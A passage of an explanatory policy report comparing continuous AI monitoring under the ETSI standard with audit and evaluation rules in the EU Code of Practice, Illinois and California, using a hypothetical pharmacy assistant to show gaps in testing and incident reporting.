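A workable rule would require automatic tests after every change and a human review after a few kinds of change. A new model version, a new tool, a weaker filter or a new group of users would always need a review, regardless of the test results. People would still disagree about what belongs on this list, but they could settle that before a particular release depended on the answer.

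### Continuous assessment under the ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification for this kind of monitoring in January 2026. TS 104 008 describes "continuous auditing-based conformity assessment", in which software repeatedly checks whether an AI system still meets a set of requirements. ETSI (2026) presents it as a way to support the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, sets out the process, which in outline has four stages:

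1. The organisation lists the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards and its own policies.
2. It turns each requirement into something software can measure, and sets a threshold.
3. Stakeholders review and approve these measurements before monitoring starts.
4. The software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds, updates the system's status and follows up on problems. It repeats this cycle on a recurring trigger.

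The pharmacy assistant might be required not to recommend dangerous doses. The software could send it 500 questions every night and raise an alarm if too many answers give doses above the safe maximum.

Conventional audits usually take place only every six to twelve months. With continuous auditing, a company can run the whole process itself, ask an outside body to review the results, or have an accredited body maintain a "living certificate" that depends on them. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explains that the results can lead a governing authority to issue or revoke a certificate.

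Shea Brown, who runs the audit company BABL AI, supports continuous monitoring but doesn't think it can replace audits. The monitoring software is itself a system, used to assess another system, so someone independent has to check that it measures the right things and that its thresholds make sense. Brown points out that the ETSI standard requires an initial approval and a new one after any significant change. When an outside body does the assessment, it must verify or formally accept the scope and measurements the company has chosen.

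Brown's company sells such audits, but his argument is sound. If the 500 nightly questions were all in English, the software would report every night that the pharmacy assistant met its requirement, while Spanish speakers got dangerous answers. An independent reviewer who asked which languages the customers spoke could prevent this.

The same mistake can occur in an initial audit, though, as it did in the March audit, so the list of measurements needs additions from user complaints, bounties and other open testing. The standard requires a new approval only after a significant change, so someone must still decide which changes are significant.

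Brown was responding to a letter from Australia's financial regulator, APRA. APRA had examined large banks, insurers and pension funds and found that few of them monitored their AI systems continuously. Many of their internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Brown argues that an organisation that cannot evaluate an AI system once probably cannot design a reliable monitor for it.

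Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose the pharmacy assistant normally gives a dangerous answer to 0.2% of the nightly questions, or one a night on average. The results for two possible thresholds are:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms a year | Average time to notice if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dangerous answers in a night | About 29 | About 2 nights |
| 5 dangerous answers in a night | About 1 | About 5 nights |

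The higher threshold looks better for this one measurement, although customers would get dangerous answers for about three more days after a real decline. A full specification might contain 100 measurements. Even if each gave one false alarm a year, staff would have to investigate about two a week and might start to dismiss them.

Automatic revocation makes false alarms more damaging. If one night's bad results cancelled the certificate, the pharmacy chain might have to switch off a safe product, which would give it a reason to set looser thresholds. An alarm should therefore mark a finding as under review, and a person should decide whether to revoke it.

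### What the European Union and Illinois require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are mandatory. Companies can meet those duties without following the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall.

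Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit. Most of the act applies from January 2027, and the audit requirement applies from January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the details. It is the engrossed version, which the chamber where the bill began passed, so the final wording may differ.

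| | EU Code | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue over $500 million |
| Regular schedule | Company reviews its safety framework every 12 months and updates its report on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Independent audit every year |
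| Between scheduled reviews | New assessment if a change or incident seriously weakens the case that the risk is acceptable | Company report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but no new audit |
| Outsiders' access | Released model, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, with exceptions | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, under security rules set by the company |
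| What the public sees | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary and redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own safety framework require. The auditor examines internal controls and reports important deviations, but does not have to test the model. An annual schedule is reasonable for that purpose because procedures change slowly, but it would be much too slow for checking the model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models have come out about every 110 days. A developer that kept up this pace would release three between audits.

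The EU Code focuses more on the model and changes to it. Before releasing a model, a company must use outside evaluators or justify not using them. It must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend for certificates. The company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing any change that would seriously weaken that case.

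The Code requires a company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rights are stronger than those METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. But the company selects the evaluators using its own published criteria, and the Code does not specify how many are adequate. The Code lists bug bounties and public evaluations only as examples of monitoring, so a company can choose other methods.

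The two systems also differ in who sees the evidence. The EU's AI Office receives a company's report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary. In Illinois, anyone can read the redacted audit report, but the engrossed bill entitles state officials only to a redacted copy. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

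Neither set of rules clearly requires a test of whether the pharmacy assistant's new email tool could leak customer records, even if both cover the model it runs on. The EU Code lists access to additional tools among the changes that may require a new assessment, so the email tool might trigger one. But the Code deals with large-scale risks from the model, and a leak of one chain's customer records would probably not qualify. Illinois would require a new report only if the change counted as a substantial modification, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides that.

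Neither set of rules would necessarily require a report on the flaw in Spanish answers before someone was harmed. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15. The Illinois act focuses on catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One child poisoned by a wrong dose would not meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

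### California and the White House Accord

California has so far focused on regulating evaluators. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that one sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether to require embedded evaluators at the leading developers and whether to define an adequate audit.

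A registry can help a company or regulator find qualified people and see who has worked where. But how often they test, what they can examine and what they may publish would depend on the contract, unless California acted on the experts' advice.

The White House Accord, which OpenAI cited in support of its agreements with outside assessors, is voluntary. A company that signed it and then skipped an assessment would damage its reputation but not break a law. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a federal requirement.

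### Money, people and incentives

Cost is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, a company that released a model every 110 days and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would pay $1 million to $2 million a year. That is at most 0.4% of the revenue at which the Illinois audit requirement begins. The cost would matter more to a small company that builds a product on someone else's model.

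Qualified people are harder to find. The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

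Suppose 15 developers each release three models a year and every audit takes six people six weeks. That would occupy about 36 specialists full time. Auditing 300 models a year would take about 240. Embedded teams of six at all 15 developers would need another 90 people, many with the same skills as the auditors. A single audit may also need experts in fields as different as mental health and computer security, so even a large enough pool of auditors could lack the right expertise.

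An audit requirement can also encourage companies to do no more than the law demands. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both auditor bills, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

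To limit this pressure, the Illinois act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor every year. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Such a fund would work better if someone other than the developer also assigned the auditor.

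More frequent audits could make this dependence worse, because an auditor would have more future work to lose. They would also take more time from the company's safety staff. Automated tests can handle routine changes at much lower cost, leaving people free to investigate new tools, serious incidents and unexplained test results.

A certificate may also stay in use after its evidence has gone out of date. The audit section of the engrossed Illinois bill requires a developer to publish the report within 30 days, but does not require the developer to mark it as outdated when the models change. A customer could find a favourable report on the developer's website 11 months later and assume that it covered the current product. Giving each finding an expiry date and publishing its status, such as valid, under review or lapsed, would take little work and prevent much of this confusion.
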